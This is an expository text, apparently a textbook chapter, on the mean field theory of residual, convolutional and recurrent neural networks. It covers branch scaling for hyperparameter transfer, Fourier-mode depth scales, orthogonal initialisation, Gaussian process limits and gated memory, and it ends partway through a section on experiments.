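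Practitioners had found by trial and error that branch factors between 0.1 and 0.3 stabilised large image networks where batch normalisation had not. Fischer, Dahmen and Helias (2023), in *Field theory for optimal signal propagation in ResNets*, explain this range by calculating how strongly the output variance responds to a change in the input variance. Their activation function is the error function, which is S-shaped. If the branch factor is too large, the stream grows into the flat parts of the curve and differences between inputs disappear. If it is too small, the branches do nothing and the network behaves like a single layer. The response has one maximum in between, at a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt L$ when the depth $L$ is large. For the depths they computed, this factor falls within the range practitioners had found.

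Fischer and colleagues' formula for the optimal branch factor depends on the bias variance and the input size only through a logarithm, so similar values suit many networks. It depends somewhat more strongly on the weights, since a factor of $1/\sigma_w$ remains outside the logarithm. Their analysis covers only the network at initialisation. They mention an experiment that points to a different rule after training, in which networks that started with branch factors of zero and adjusted them while learning ended up with factors proportional to $1/L$.

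### Why training may call for 1/L

A large model is too expensive to train many times, so engineers want to tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it. Maximal update parameterisation (μP) makes this possible when the models differ only in width. It scales the initial weights and learning rates so that a training step changes the signals inside the network by a similar amount at every width. The best learning rate can still change with depth.

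In *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks*, Bordelon, Noci and colleagues (2023) combined μP with residual branches scaled by $1/\sqrt L$. The best learning rate then stayed about the same across widths and depths in convolutional residual networks on CIFAR-10, and it also transferred in vision transformers. Normalisation layers without the $1/\sqrt L$ factor also helped the learning rate transfer, but less consistently.

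Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Programs VI*, explain why training constrains the scaling differently from initialisation. At initialisation the $L$ branches are independent, so contributions of size $1/\sqrt L$ add up to a total of order 1. A gradient step produces correlated changes in the branches, so each change must be of size $1/L$ to keep the total of order 1. If the branch factor is $L^{-\alpha}$, the change in the weights must therefore be of order $L^{\alpha-1}$. Any $\alpha$ from 1/2 to 1 meets both requirements. Yang and colleagues prefer 1/2 because with larger values neighbouring layers compute nearly the same thing.

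Their argument for 1/2 applies to branches with a single weight matrix. For deeper branches, including those in transformers, they found that the best settings shifted with depth whatever the scaling. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, reached a different conclusion. Consider a branch with two weights and a single neuron,

$$x^l=x^{l-1}+L^{-\alpha}\,w_2w_1\,x^{l-1}.$$

When a training step changes both weights in a branch by an amount of order $L^{\alpha-1}$, the terms in which only one weight has changed are of order $L^{-\alpha}\cdot L^{\alpha-1}=1/L$, as required. The term containing the product of both changes is of order $L^{-\alpha}\cdot L^{2(\alpha-1)}=L^{\alpha-2}$, which is smaller by a factor of $L^{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=1/2$ and 100 layers it is ten times smaller, and in the limit of infinite depth each branch responds to training as if it were linear in its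 weights. The two kinds of term are of the same order only when $\alpha=1$. Dey and colleagues call the resulting set of rules CompleteP.

We cannot make this choice from the mean field recursions, because with a factor of $1/L$ the signal barely changes at initialisation. In the ReLU example with 100 layers, $p$ would grow by about 1.3 percent from input to output and correlations would hardly change. The initial signal only requires $\alpha\ge1/2$, so the case for $\alpha=1$ depends entirely on what happens during training.

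### Evidence from language models

Dey and colleagues trained transformers of 2 to 128 layers. Of the rules they compared, only $\alpha=1$ kept both the best learning rate and the best initial weight scale stable across depth. With AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, the learning rate scales like $L^{\alpha-1}$, so under CompleteP it does not depend on depth. In models with 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8 percent less computation than μP to reach the same loss at 32 layers, and 34.4 percent less at 179 layers. The version with $\alpha=1/2$ was less efficient than μP at both depths.

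Despite the larger saving at 179 layers, the deep, narrow model had a higher loss with CompleteP than a 32-layer model of about the same size (2.330 against 2.286). CompleteP reduced the disadvantage of great depth but did not remove it. The theory assumes a fixed amount of training data, whereas in these runs the data grew with the model.

Later work has mostly supported the $1/L$ rule. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, reconcile it with the earlier $1/\sqrt L$ rule. A branch with one weight matrix allows factors as large as $1/\sqrt L$, but a branch with two or more needs $1/L$ because of the product term. In their experiments on models like GPT-2, settings often failed to transfer under the $1/\sqrt L$ rules. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) extends the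 $1/L$ rule to a family of newer optimisers and finds it effective from 3 to 192 layers.

Wong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness*, justify $1/L$ scaling without assuming random weights. If each layer can amplify a disturbance by at most $1+C/L$, then $L$ layers amplify it by at most $e^C$. A similar argument bounds how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move, which limits the size of a safe training step. The bound covers trained weights as well as initial ones, as long as the weights stay within a fixed range. It is a worst-case bound, so it shows that $1/L$ is sufficient for this kind of stability but not that it is necessary. In tests on GPT-2 models of 2 to 128 layers, the best learning rate stayed aligned across depths for two newer optimisers, Muon and MOGA, but drifted downwards at the largest depths with AdamW.

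How much the branch factor matters seems to depend on the optimiser. *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) reports the same best learning rate at 2, 16 and 64 layers, with or without scaled branches. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), which uses a variant of Muon, the best learning rate stayed near 0.015 between 8 and 24 layers with the $1/\sqrt L$ rules, but fell from 0.016 to 0.008 without them. This range of depths is narrow, and $1/\sqrt L$ changes by a factor of only 1.7 across it. The best losses were comparable with and without the rules, so the rules reduced the tuning needed but did not improve the model.

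The form of the residual connection may matter more for the final loss. *DepthBench* (2026) compares language models of similar size and finds that whether extra depth helps depends strongly on the kind of residual connection. Models with two newer designs, hyper-connections (HC) and Full AttnRes, kept improving as they became deeper and narrower.

Networks that reuse their layers need separate treatment, because the $1/\sqrt L$ argument relies on independent branches. *Loop-μP* (2026) studies looped transformers, which send the residual stream through the same stack of layers several times. After training, the changes that different passes made to the stream were positively correlated, except for those of the final pass. In an ordinary 48-layer model, the changes were similar mostly between nearby layers.

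### Depth as a substitute for width

Small branches also weaken the need for wide layers. When each of many layers adds only a little to the stream, the law of large numbers can work across layers as well as across neurons. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) proves a result of this kind for the whole of a fixed number of training steps. Each branch has $M$ hidden neurons, the stream has a fixed width, and the branch factor is of order $1/(LM)$, where the extra $1/M$ averages over the hidden neurons. The output then differs from its infinite-depth limit by at most an amount of order

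$$\frac1L+\frac{1}{\sqrt{LM}} .$$

The second term depends on the total number of hidden neurons in all layers, so a very deep network behaves as if it were infinitely wide even when $M$ is small. In practice, engineers usually widen the residual stream along with the branches, and the random fluctuations in a single layer then stay the same size however wide it is. According to *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (2026), training of the whole network still converges to a deterministic limit, although individual layers need not.

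## Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer computes its output at each position from the few positions around it, so unlike a fully connected layer, it takes account of which pixels in an image are neighbours. It does this using filters, small sets of weights that are each applied at every position. This weight sharing means that a filter that responds to vertical edges, for example, does so anywhere in the image. The outputs of one filter across the whole image form a channel, and a layer with $N$ filters has $N$ channels.

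For a row of $n$ positions (images add a second direction but no new ideas), the pre-activation of channel $i$ at position $\alpha$ is

$$h_i^l(\alpha)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k}W_{ij}^l(\beta)\,\phi\!\left(h_j^{l-1}(\alpha+\beta)\right)+b_i^l .$$

The filter covers $2k+1$ positions, so each neuron sums $N(2k+1)$ terms, and each weight has variance $\sigma_w^2/(N(2k+1))$. The theory treats the row as a ring to avoid special cases at the ends.

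### Why the number of channels goes to infinity

Mean field theory needs an average over many independent neurons. Different channels have separate weights, so they are independent once the previous layer is fixed. Neurons at different positions in one channel share weights, so averaging over positions would not remove the randomness of those weights. A larger image also adds no terms to the sum inside a neuron. The number of channels therefore plays the role of width, as *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) also notes, and the image size stays fixed. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) develops the theory in the limit of many channels and points out that it holds even for small images.

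Anastasia Borovykh (2018) took a different limit, in which the filter size grows. Garriga-Alonso, Rasmussen and Aitchison (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks as shallow Gaussian Processes*, object that such a network cannot be applied to real images because they are finite.

### The covariance between positions

In a fully connected network, one number, $q$, describes the signal from one input. In a convolutional network, the signals at two positions of the same image also covary, because they pass through the same filters. Let $\Sigma_{\alpha,\alpha'}^l$ be the covariance between the pre-activations at positions $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ in one channel. To find it, multiply $h_i^l(\alpha)$ by $h_i^l(\alpha')$ and average over the weights and biases of layer $l$. The product of two weights averages to zero unless they are the same weight, with the same input channel $j$ and the same offset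 $\beta$. What remains is

$$\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2k+1}\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k}\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\phi\!\left(h_j^{l-1}(\alpha+\beta)\right)\phi\!\left(h_j^{l-1}(\alpha'+\beta)\right).$$

With many channels, the average over $j$ becomes the same Gaussian integral as for two inputs to a fully connected network. Write $F(\Sigma)_{\alpha,\alpha'}$ for the covariance that a fully connected layer would produce from two signals with the variances and covariance that $\Sigma$ gives for $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$. Then

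$$\Sigma_{\alpha,\alpha'}^l=\frac{1}{2k+1}\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k}F(\Sigma^{l-1})_{\alpha+\beta,\,\alpha'+\beta}.$$

A convolutional layer thus applies the fully connected map to every pair of positions and then averages the results over the filter. Both positions shift by the same $\beta$, so the average combines only pairs that are the same distance apart. The recursion also holds when $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are positions in two different images, as *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) writes out.

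### The same phases, but many depth scales

If every position has length $q^*$ and every pair of positions has correlation $c^*$, the fully connected map leaves these values unchanged, and so does the filter, because it averages equal numbers. The fixed points are therefore those of the fully connected network, and they have the same stability. The filter cannot make a stable fixed point unstable, because an average of deviations cannot exceed the largest of them. It also cannot make an unstable one stable, because a deviation that is equal at all positions passes through the average unchanged.

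The edge of chaos therefore remains at $\chi_1=1$. In the ordered phase, all positions in an image end up with the same signal, while in the chaotic phase every pair of positions ends up differing by the same amount. Squared gradients again change by a factor of $\chi_1$ per layer. Xiao and colleagues confirmed this in a random network with 100 layers and 2,000 channels, where gradients vanished at $\sigma_w^2=1$, exploded at $\sigma_w^2=4.25$, and closely followed the predicted rates at values in between.

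The approach to the fixed point is different. Take all pairs of positions at some fixed distance and let $\epsilon_\alpha$ be the deviation of their covariance from its final value, as a function of where the pair is. Near the fixed point, each layer multiplies $\epsilon_\alpha$ by $\chi_{c^*}$, the slope of the correlation map, and averages it over the filter. A wave that goes through $f$ cycles around the ring keeps its shape under this averaging and only changes in size, by the factor

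$$\lambda_f=\frac{1}{2k+1}\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f\beta}{n}\right).$$

These waves are called Fourier modes, and any pattern of deviations is a sum of them. Each mode has its own depth scale,

$$\xi_f=-\frac{1}{\ln\left(\chi_{c^*}|\lambda_f|\right)} .$$

The uniform mode, $f=0$, has $\lambda_0=1$ and so keeps the fully connected depth scale $\xi_c$. The other modes shrink faster.

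Consider a filter of width 3 on a ring of 8 positions, at the edge of chaos, where $\chi_{c^*}=1$. The wave with one cycle has the values 1, 0.707, 0, −0.707, −1 and so on. At its peak, the filter averages 0.707, 1 and 0.707, which gives 0.805. The same calculation for every mode gives:

| Cycles around the ring | Factor per layer | Depth scale in layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.805 | 4.6 |
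| 2 | 0.333 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −0.138 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.333 | 0.9 |

If neighbouring positions are more strongly correlated in the left half of an image than in the right half, only about 1.3 percent of that contrast remains after 20 layers. The network preserves the average covariance at each distance over the whole image, but not how it varied across the image. Even this average fades, as in any network at the edge of chaos, but slowly rather than exponentially. Larger images lose their spatial detail more slowly because the averaging acts like diffusion, so the longest finite depth scale grows with the square of the number of positions. With 32 positions, it is about 78 layers.

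To test the prediction, Xiao and colleagues simulated many random networks on rings of 10 positions, started them close to the fixed point, and measured each Fourier mode separately. The modes decayed at different rates, which closely matched the theory.

### Putting all the variance at the centre

The factors $\lambda_f$ depend on how the variance is spread over the filter. Give the weights at offset $\beta$ the variance $\sigma_w^2v_\beta/N$, where the $v_\beta$ add up to 1. The plain average in the recursion becomes a weighted one, and for a symmetric filter

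$$\lambda_f=\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k}v_\beta\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f\beta}{n}\right).$$

If all the variance is at the centre, then $v_0=1$ and the rest are zero. Only the $\cos 0=1$ term remains, so every $\lambda_f$ is 1, and every depth scale is infinite at the edge of chaos.

A drawback of this choice is that the layer does not combine neighbouring positions at initialisation. It amounts to a fully connected layer applied at each position separately. The weights away from the centre start at zero and the network has to learn them, which it can do because their gradients are not zero.

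### Orthogonal kernels

Convolution is linear, so we can write it as a large matrix and apply the earlier analysis of the Jacobian's singular values. With independent Gaussian weights, the singular values of this matrix spread out as they do in a fully connected layer, which prevents dynamical isometry (all singular values of the end-to-end Jacobian close to 1). Dynamical isometry requires a convolution that preserves the squared length of every input, summed over all positions and channels. Xiao and colleagues call the weights of such a convolution an orthogonal kernel. "Kernel" here means the array of filter weights in a layer, not the kernel of a Gaussian process.

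It is not obvious that random convolutions of this kind exist, since the same weights must work at every position. The construction comes from a 1994 paper on wavelets by Kautsky and Turcajová. Start with a filter of width 2. Let $x(\alpha)$ be the vector of all channel values at position $\alpha$, and let $P$ be a matrix that projects such vectors onto a random subspace, so that $I-P$ projects onto the perpendicular subspace. The convolution is

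$$y(\alpha)=P\,x(\alpha)+(I-P)\,x(\alpha+1).$$

The two parts of $y(\alpha)$ are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. Over the ring, each $x(\alpha)$ contributes its $P$ part once and its $I-P$ part once, and the squared lengths of these parts add up to that of $x(\alpha)$. The convolution therefore preserves the total squared length. It moves the components along some directions in channel space by one position and leaves the other components where they are.

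Two such convolutions in a row, with different random projections, form an orthogonal filter of width 3, and each additional convolution adds 1 to the width. In two dimensions, each step uses one projection for rows and another for columns. A final multiplication by a random orthogonal matrix mixes the channels.

Orthogonal kernels solve the singular value problem but not the Fourier mode problem, because each layer still averages the covariances over the filter. Xiao and colleagues describe these kernels as spatially uniform, which is only roughly true. If each projection keeps half the directions, a filter of width 3 has half its variance at the centre and a quarter at each outer offset. On 8 positions, the slowest decaying mode is then multiplied by 0.854 at each layer, so its depth scale is 6.3 layers, compared with 4.6 for uniform variance.

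The Delta-Orthogonal initialisation solves both problems and is simpler:

1. Draw a random orthogonal matrix $H$ with one row per input channel and one column per output channel. (If there are more output channels than input channels, the rows of $H$ are perpendicular and have length 1.)
2. Set every weight in the filter to zero.
3. Put $H$ at the centre of the filter, multiplied by the $\sigma_w$ of the chosen point on the edge of chaos.

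### How deep convolutional networks train

Xiao and colleagues tested the theory on tanh networks without residual connections or normalisation. Three convolutional layers first reduced each image to a grid of 7 by 7 positions for MNIST or 8 by 8 for CIFAR-10. These layers fed a block of up to 10,000 convolutional layers with 3 by 3 filters, followed by a layer that averaged over all positions and a fully connected output layer. The block had 256 channels, or 128 if it had more than 256 layers.

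They trained networks on MNIST with depths from 10 to 600 layers and $\sigma_w^2$ from 0 to 4, and recorded the training accuracy after 500, 2,500, 10,000 and 100,000 steps. The trainable region closely followed the curve $6\xi_c$. The theory predicts the shape of this curve, but the factor of 6 is again empirical. If the argument about training time in fully connected networks carries over, increasing the number of steps from 500 to 100,000 should add about five depth scales to the trainable depth in the ordered phase, so one multiple of $\xi_c$ cannot fit all four training times equally well.

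The bias variance in these runs was only $2\times10^{-5}$, which gives $q^*\approx0.025$ on the edge of chaos. At this value, tanh is almost linear and the correlation between inputs grows very slowly. Two perpendicular signals reach a correlation of only about 0.5 after 1,000 layers.

Orthogonal kernels greatly sped up the training of a 4,000-layer network on MNIST. With Gaussian weights of the same variance, accuracy was below 60 percent after 90,000 steps, or about 60 passes through the training data. With orthogonal weights, test accuracy exceeded 60 percent after one pass and reached 95 percent after 10,000 steps. This network was more than thirty times as deep as it was wide. In fully connected networks, too, orthogonal weights help most when depth is large compared with width.

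On CIFAR-10, networks with spatially uniform orthogonal kernels trained quickly, but their test accuracy fell as depth increased. They fitted all the training images at every depth from 32 layers up, except at 8,192 layers, where the run ended early. Test accuracy was about 70 percent at 2,048 layers, and the deepest network did only marginally better than a fully connected one. With Gaussian weights, test accuracy was already below 70 percent at 259 layers.

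The loss of the non-uniform Fourier modes would explain this, and another experiment supports that explanation. Xiao and colleagues trained networks with five kinds of Gaussian filter, ranging from all the variance at the centre to an even spread. Test accuracy fell faster with depth when the variance was spread more evenly, with differences appearing from about 35 layers. All five used Gaussian weights at the edge of chaos, so the result does not depend on orthogonality.

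With the Delta-Orthogonal initialisation, networks of 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 layers all trained in about the same number of passes through the data. The 10,000-layer network reached 99 percent test accuracy on MNIST and 82 percent on CIFAR-10.

However, no network that began by shrinking the image did better than 82 percent. A network with only 50 layers that kept the image at full size reached 89.9 percent, about as good as the best tanh network Xiao and colleagues could find in the literature. They concluded that test accuracy stops improving somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers, and inferred that residual connections and batch normalisation probably define a better class of models as well as making deep networks trainable. The experiments show that depth alone brought no gain in these tanh networks, but they did not include residual or normalised networks for comparison.

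*Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks* (Labatie, 2019) is more pessimistic about plain networks, and its analysis does not take the number of channels to infinity. With ReLU and the usual Gaussian weights, either the signals from all inputs shrink towards a single point or line, or the network amplifies noise exponentially with depth. This does not contradict the 10,000-layer result, which needed tanh and a special initialisation.

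### Why weight sharing disappears from the Gaussian process limit

A random convolutional network becomes a Gaussian process as its number of channels goes to infinity, just as a fully connected network does as its width goes to infinity. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues showed this in 2018. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018) also showed it, in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, letting the numbers of channels in all layers grow together. Their proof also justifies Xiao and colleagues' assumption that pre-activations are Gaussian. The kernel is computed with the covariance recursion above, applied to two images $x$ and $x'$.

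The last step turns a grid of positions into a single output. One common method gives every position its own independent output weights. Writing $K_{\alpha,\alpha'}(x,x')$ for the covariance between the activations at position $\alpha$ of $x$ and position $\alpha'$ of $x'$, the kernel of the output is then

$$K(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}\sum_{\alpha}K_{\alpha,\alpha}(x,x').$$

Only covariances between matching positions appear in the output covariance, because the products of output weights at different positions average to zero. In the layers below, the recursion shifts both positions by the same offset, so a covariance between matching positions depends only on covariances between matching positions in the previous layer. Covariances between different positions therefore do not affect the output covariance.

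These covariances between different positions are the only ones that weight sharing affects. A locally connected network has the same connections as a convolutional one but separate weights at each position. Its covariances between different positions are zero, while those between matching positions are the same as in the convolutional network. The two networks therefore have the same kernel and become the same Gaussian process.

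For example, the two-pixel images $x=(1,0)$ and $x'=(0,1)$ differ only by a shift of one pixel. With a filter of width 1, ReLU and no biases, the hidden layer computes the same features for both images, but at different positions. The output layer multiplies the features at each position by independent weights, so the outputs for $x$ and $x'$ are uncorrelated.

Pooling restores the connection. A global average pooling layer averages each channel over all positions before the output weights, which gives

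$$K(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n^2}\sum_{\alpha,\alpha'}K_{\alpha,\alpha'}(x,x').$$

Now every pair of positions contributes to the kernel, and the outputs for $x$ and $x'$ are identical. Including every pair takes a lot of computation, since a 32 by 32 pixel image has 1,024 matching pairs of positions but about a million pairs in total. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues left out pooling for this reason. Without it, computing the kernel for two images takes about as much computation as running a network with one filter per layer.

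### What the limit costs in accuracy

A Gaussian process can make predictions without training a network. Conditioning it on labelled images gives the average prediction of an infinitely wide network after Bayesian training, which weights every setting of the parameters by its prior probability and its fit to the labels. On MNIST, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues obtained errors of 1.03 percent with a convolutional kernel, 0.93 percent with a residual one and 0.84 percent with the kernel of a 32-layer residual network. The fully connected kernel of Lee and colleagues had an error of 1.21 percent, and a trained residual network had an error of 0.41 percent.

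CIFAR-10 shows the role of weight sharing more clearly. Novak and colleagues report these test errors, in percent, for Gaussian processes and for finite networks that fit all their training images:

| Architecture | Gaussian process | Trained finite network |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 41.06 | 45.52 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 32.86 | 24.76 |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 22.57 | 14.85 |

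The infinite network has a lower error than the finite one in the fully connected case, but an error about 8 points higher in the convolutional cases. The comparison with pooling is rougher, because Novak and colleagues could evaluate only one such Gaussian process. Without pooling, the trained network's advantage depends on the learning rate. The error of 24.76 is for ReLU networks trained with a large learning rate. With a small one, the error was 33.31, about the same as for the Gaussian process. Locally connected networks showed no such advantage over their infinite limit, so Novak and colleagues conjecture that weight sharing is responsible, though they could not separate its effect from those of finite width and the training method.

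The phase diagram also applies to the kernel. As Novak and colleagues increased the depth, the weight and bias variances that gave accurate predictions concentrated around the edge of chaos. Away from it, the kernel of a deep network has nearly the same value for every pair of distinct images.

### Later work on weight sharing

The effect of weight sharing disappears only if the weights within a filter are independent. If $W_{ij}(\beta)$ and $W_{ij}(\beta')$ are correlated, their product no longer averages to zero, and the recursion for covariances at matching positions also includes covariances between different positions. According to *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021), Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk showed that such correlated weights preserve the effect of weight sharing and improve performance. Correlated weights may also be more realistic, since the weights within the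 filters of a trained 20-layer residual network were strongly correlated.

A finite number of channels can have a similar effect. Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues (2023), in *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning*, studied networks with one hidden layer after Bayesian training, letting the number of channels and the number of training images grow in proportion. The effective kernel of a convolutional network is then proportional to

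$$\sum_{\alpha,\alpha'}M_{\alpha,\alpha'}\,K_{\alpha,\alpha'}(x,x'),$$

where the matrix $M$ depends on the training data. With infinitely many channels and a fixed training set, $M$ becomes the identity matrix and only matching positions remain. In a locally connected network $M$ is always diagonal, and in a fully connected one it is a single number. Only the convolutional network can therefore learn which pairs of positions matter.

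Their derivation is partly informal, but the results of an experiment are consistent with it. They trained networks to distinguish cars from planes in 500 CIFAR-10 images. As width increased, the test loss of the fully connected network fell steadily towards its infinite-width value, while the test loss of the convolutional networks was lowest at about 50 channels and then rose towards its infinite-width value.

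In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) measured the benefit of weight sharing during ordinary gradient descent. They trained a convolutional and a locally connected network to imitate a fixed convolutional one, with a single filter and many input features at each of $P$ positions. When the inputs at different positions are uncorrelated, both networks follow the same learning curve, but the locally connected one needs exactly $P$ times as many training steps.

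Correlations between positions can reduce the advantage of weight sharing. With noisy labels and equal learning rates, the convolutional network ends with a larger error than the locally connected one. If each network uses the best learning rate for the length of its training, the locally connected network has the lower error after short runs and the convolutional network has the lower error after long runs. Neighbouring parts of a photograph are strongly correlated, so weight sharing probably speeds up learning on real images by less than a factor of $P$.

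## Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state of $N$ numbers from each step to the next. In the simplest kind, the vanilla recurrent network, the pre-activations at step $t$ are

$$h_i^t=\sum_{j=1}^{N}W_{ij}\,\phi(h_j^{t-1})+\sum_{k=1}^{M}V_{ik}\,x_k^t+b_i ,$$

where $x^t$ is the current input, a list of $M$ numbers, and each $V_{ik}$ has variance $\sigma_v^2/M$. The state is $\phi(h^t)$. *Lecture notes* (2026), a course on the theory of wide networks, unrolls such a network in time, so that $T$ steps become $T$ layers of a deep network. Every layer then has the same weight matrix $W$.

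Sharing $W$ across time steps breaks the simple argument for Gaussian pre-activations. In a feedforward network we could hold one layer fixed and draw new weights for the next. In a recurrent network the state at step $t-1$ already depends on $W$, so the terms in the sum over $j$ are no longer independent. For example, after two steps of a network without activation function, inputs or biases, the state of neuron $i$ is a sum of terms $W_{ij}W_{jk}h_k^0$. With separate matrices every term would average to zero, but with a shared matrix the term $W_{ii}^2h_i^0$ has mean $\sigma_w^2h_i^0/N$. This is negligible in a wide network after two steps, but longer sequences produce many more terms with repeated weights.

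### Chaos in continuous time

Physicists had a mean field theory for recurrent networks long before the one for deep networks. In 1988 Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers studied neurons that change continuously and receive no input:

$$\frac{dh_i}{dt}=-h_i+\sum_jW_{ij}\tanh(h_j).$$

Their theory replaces the sum with random noise. The correlation of the noise at two different times must equal $\sigma_w^2$ times the correlation of the outputs of the neurons that produce the noise, and this requirement determines the solution. The weights stay fixed, and the theory is exact for infinitely many neurons.

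The network passes from rest to chaos at $\sigma_w=1$. Close to rest, $\tanh(h)\approx h$, so the matrix $W-I$ determines how the activity evolves. The eigenvalues of a large random $W$ fill a disc of radius $\sigma_w$, and once this radius exceeds 1, some patterns of activity grow instead of decaying. A tanh feedforward network without biases has the same critical value.

Above the transition, two almost identical starting states separate exponentially, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (Pazó, 2024) notes that this rate rises gradually from zero for tanh, and shows that the transition becomes abrupt if the activation function is less steep at zero than on either side. *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks* (Crisanti and Sompolinsky, 2018) rederives the 1988 equations by a method that also gives the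 conditions for their solutions to be stable.

### The untied-weights approximation

*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of RNNs* (Chen, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2018) gives a theory for networks that receive inputs and work in discrete steps, as machine learning requires. It treats $W$ as if it were drawn anew at every step. With these untied weights, the central limit theorem applies again, and the feedforward equations hold with time in place of depth.

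Let $R$ be the mean square of the inputs, and let $c_x$ be the correlation between the inputs of two sequences at the same step. If both are constant in time, then

$$q^t=\sigma_w^2\int Dz\,\phi\!\left(\sqrt{q^{t-1}}z\right)^2+\sigma_v^2R+\sigma_b^2,$$

$$c^t=\frac1{q^*}\left[\sigma_w^2\int Dz_1Dz_2\,\phi(u_1)\,\phi(u_2)+\sigma_v^2R\,c_x+\sigma_b^2\right].$$

The slope of the second map at its fixed point, $\chi_{c^*}$, has the same formula as before, but the depth scale $\xi_c=-1/\ln\chi_{c^*}$ is now a number of time steps. It measures the network's memory, because once $c$ has reached its fixed point, the state no longer shows how similar the early parts of two sequences were.

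### Why changing inputs limit memory

If two sequences have identical inputs from some step onwards, $c_x=1$ and the phases are those of a feedforward network. If the inputs differ, two identical states do not stay identical. Putting $c^{t-1}=1$ into the map gives

$$c^t=1-\frac{\sigma_v^2R\,(1-c_x)}{q^*},$$

which is below 1. The ordered phase therefore disappears, for much the same reason as it does under dropout.

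The graph of the correlation map shows why the critical point disappears. The graph bends upwards between $c=0$ and $c=1$. It starts at or above zero when the inputs are unrelated or positively correlated, and it now ends below 1, so it crosses the diagonal with a slope of less than 1. The memory is therefore finite for every choice of weight variance.

Differences between input sequences can greatly shorten $\xi_c$. In a tanh network without biases whose inputs contribute $\sigma_v^2R=0.05$, the critical values are again $\sigma_w^2\approx1.761$ and $q^*\approx0.570$. For identical inputs, $\xi_c$ is infinite. For unrelated inputs, $c^*=0$ and the correlation map has slope 0.875 there, so $\xi_c$ is about 7.5 steps and only 2 percent of an initial correlation remains after 30 steps. Weaker inputs shorten $\xi_c$ less.

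The average growth of gradients per step is still $\chi_1$, which does not depend on $c_x$, so a network can have stable gradients but a short memory.

### How a gate lengthens memory

Most recurrent networks in practical use have gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other signals in the network. To isolate their effect, Chen and colleagues designed the minimalRNN, which has a single gate per neuron. Write $s_i^t$ for the state, which is no longer simply $\phi(h_i^t)$, and let $x_i^t$ be the input after a preliminary layer has converted it to $N$ numbers. Then

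$$h_i^t=\sum_jW_{ij}s_j^{t-1}+\sum_jV_{ij}x_j^t+b_i,\qquad u_i^t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-h_i^t}},$$

$$s_i^t=u_i^t\,s_i^{t-1}+(1-u_i^t)\,x_i^t .$$

A gate $u$ near 1 keeps the old state, and a gate near 0 replaces it with the input. The biases here have mean $\mu_b$, called the gate bias, which can be nonzero.

Now send in two sequences $a$ and $b$, and let $Q_{ab}$ be the mean product of their states. If the gates are roughly independent of the old state, which Chen and colleagues believe becomes exact at infinite width,

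$$Q_{ab}^t=Q_{ab}^{t-1}\,\langle u_au_b\rangle+R\,c_x\,\langle(1-u_a)(1-u_b)\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets denote averages over neurons. Suppose $Q_{ab}$ is slightly off its final value. The first average passes on a fraction $\langle u_au_b\rangle$ of the error. The error also shifts the correlation between the gates themselves, which adds a second term:

$$\chi_{c^*}=\langle u_au_b\rangle+\sigma_w^2\,(Q_{ab}+R\,c_x)\,\langle u_a'u_b'\rangle .$$

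Here $u'$ is the derivative of the gate function. As the gate bias rises, every $u$ approaches 1 and every $u'$ approaches 0. The slope $\chi_{c^*}$ then tends to 1 for any inputs, which no setting of a vanilla network can achieve.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate if the pre-activations lie in a narrow range around $\mu_b$. Keeping only the first term,

$$\chi_{c^*}\approx\frac{1}{(1+e^{-\mu_b})^2},\qquad \xi_c\approx\frac{1}{2\ln(1+e^{-\mu_b})}\approx\tfrac12e^{\mu_b}.$$

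This estimate gives a memory of less than one step at a gate bias of 0, about 28 steps at 4 and 202 steps at 6. Each unit of bias multiplies the memory by roughly 2.7. A larger bias also makes the network take in new information more slowly. At a gate bias of 6, each input enters the state with a weight of only 0.0025. The estimate is valid only for small weights. With $\sigma_w=6.88$, which Chen and colleagues used in several experiments, the pre-activations spread widely and many gates are far from their typical value.

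Gates also help gradients propagate. The Jacobian of one step is the diagonal matrix of the gates plus a term in which $W$ is multiplied by $u'$. With a high gate bias, the Jacobian is close to the identity matrix, so all its singular values are close to 1 whether $W$ is Gaussian or orthogonal. Like a feedforward tanh network, a vanilla recurrent network needs orthogonal weights and a small $q^*$ to come near dynamical isometry.

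### Tests on handwritten digits

Chen and colleagues simulated 1,000 minimalRNNs with 8,192 neurons each. With untied weights, the correlations followed the theory very closely. With tied weights, meaning that the same $W$ is used at every step, the agreement was still good for many settings but broke down deeper in the chaotic phase.

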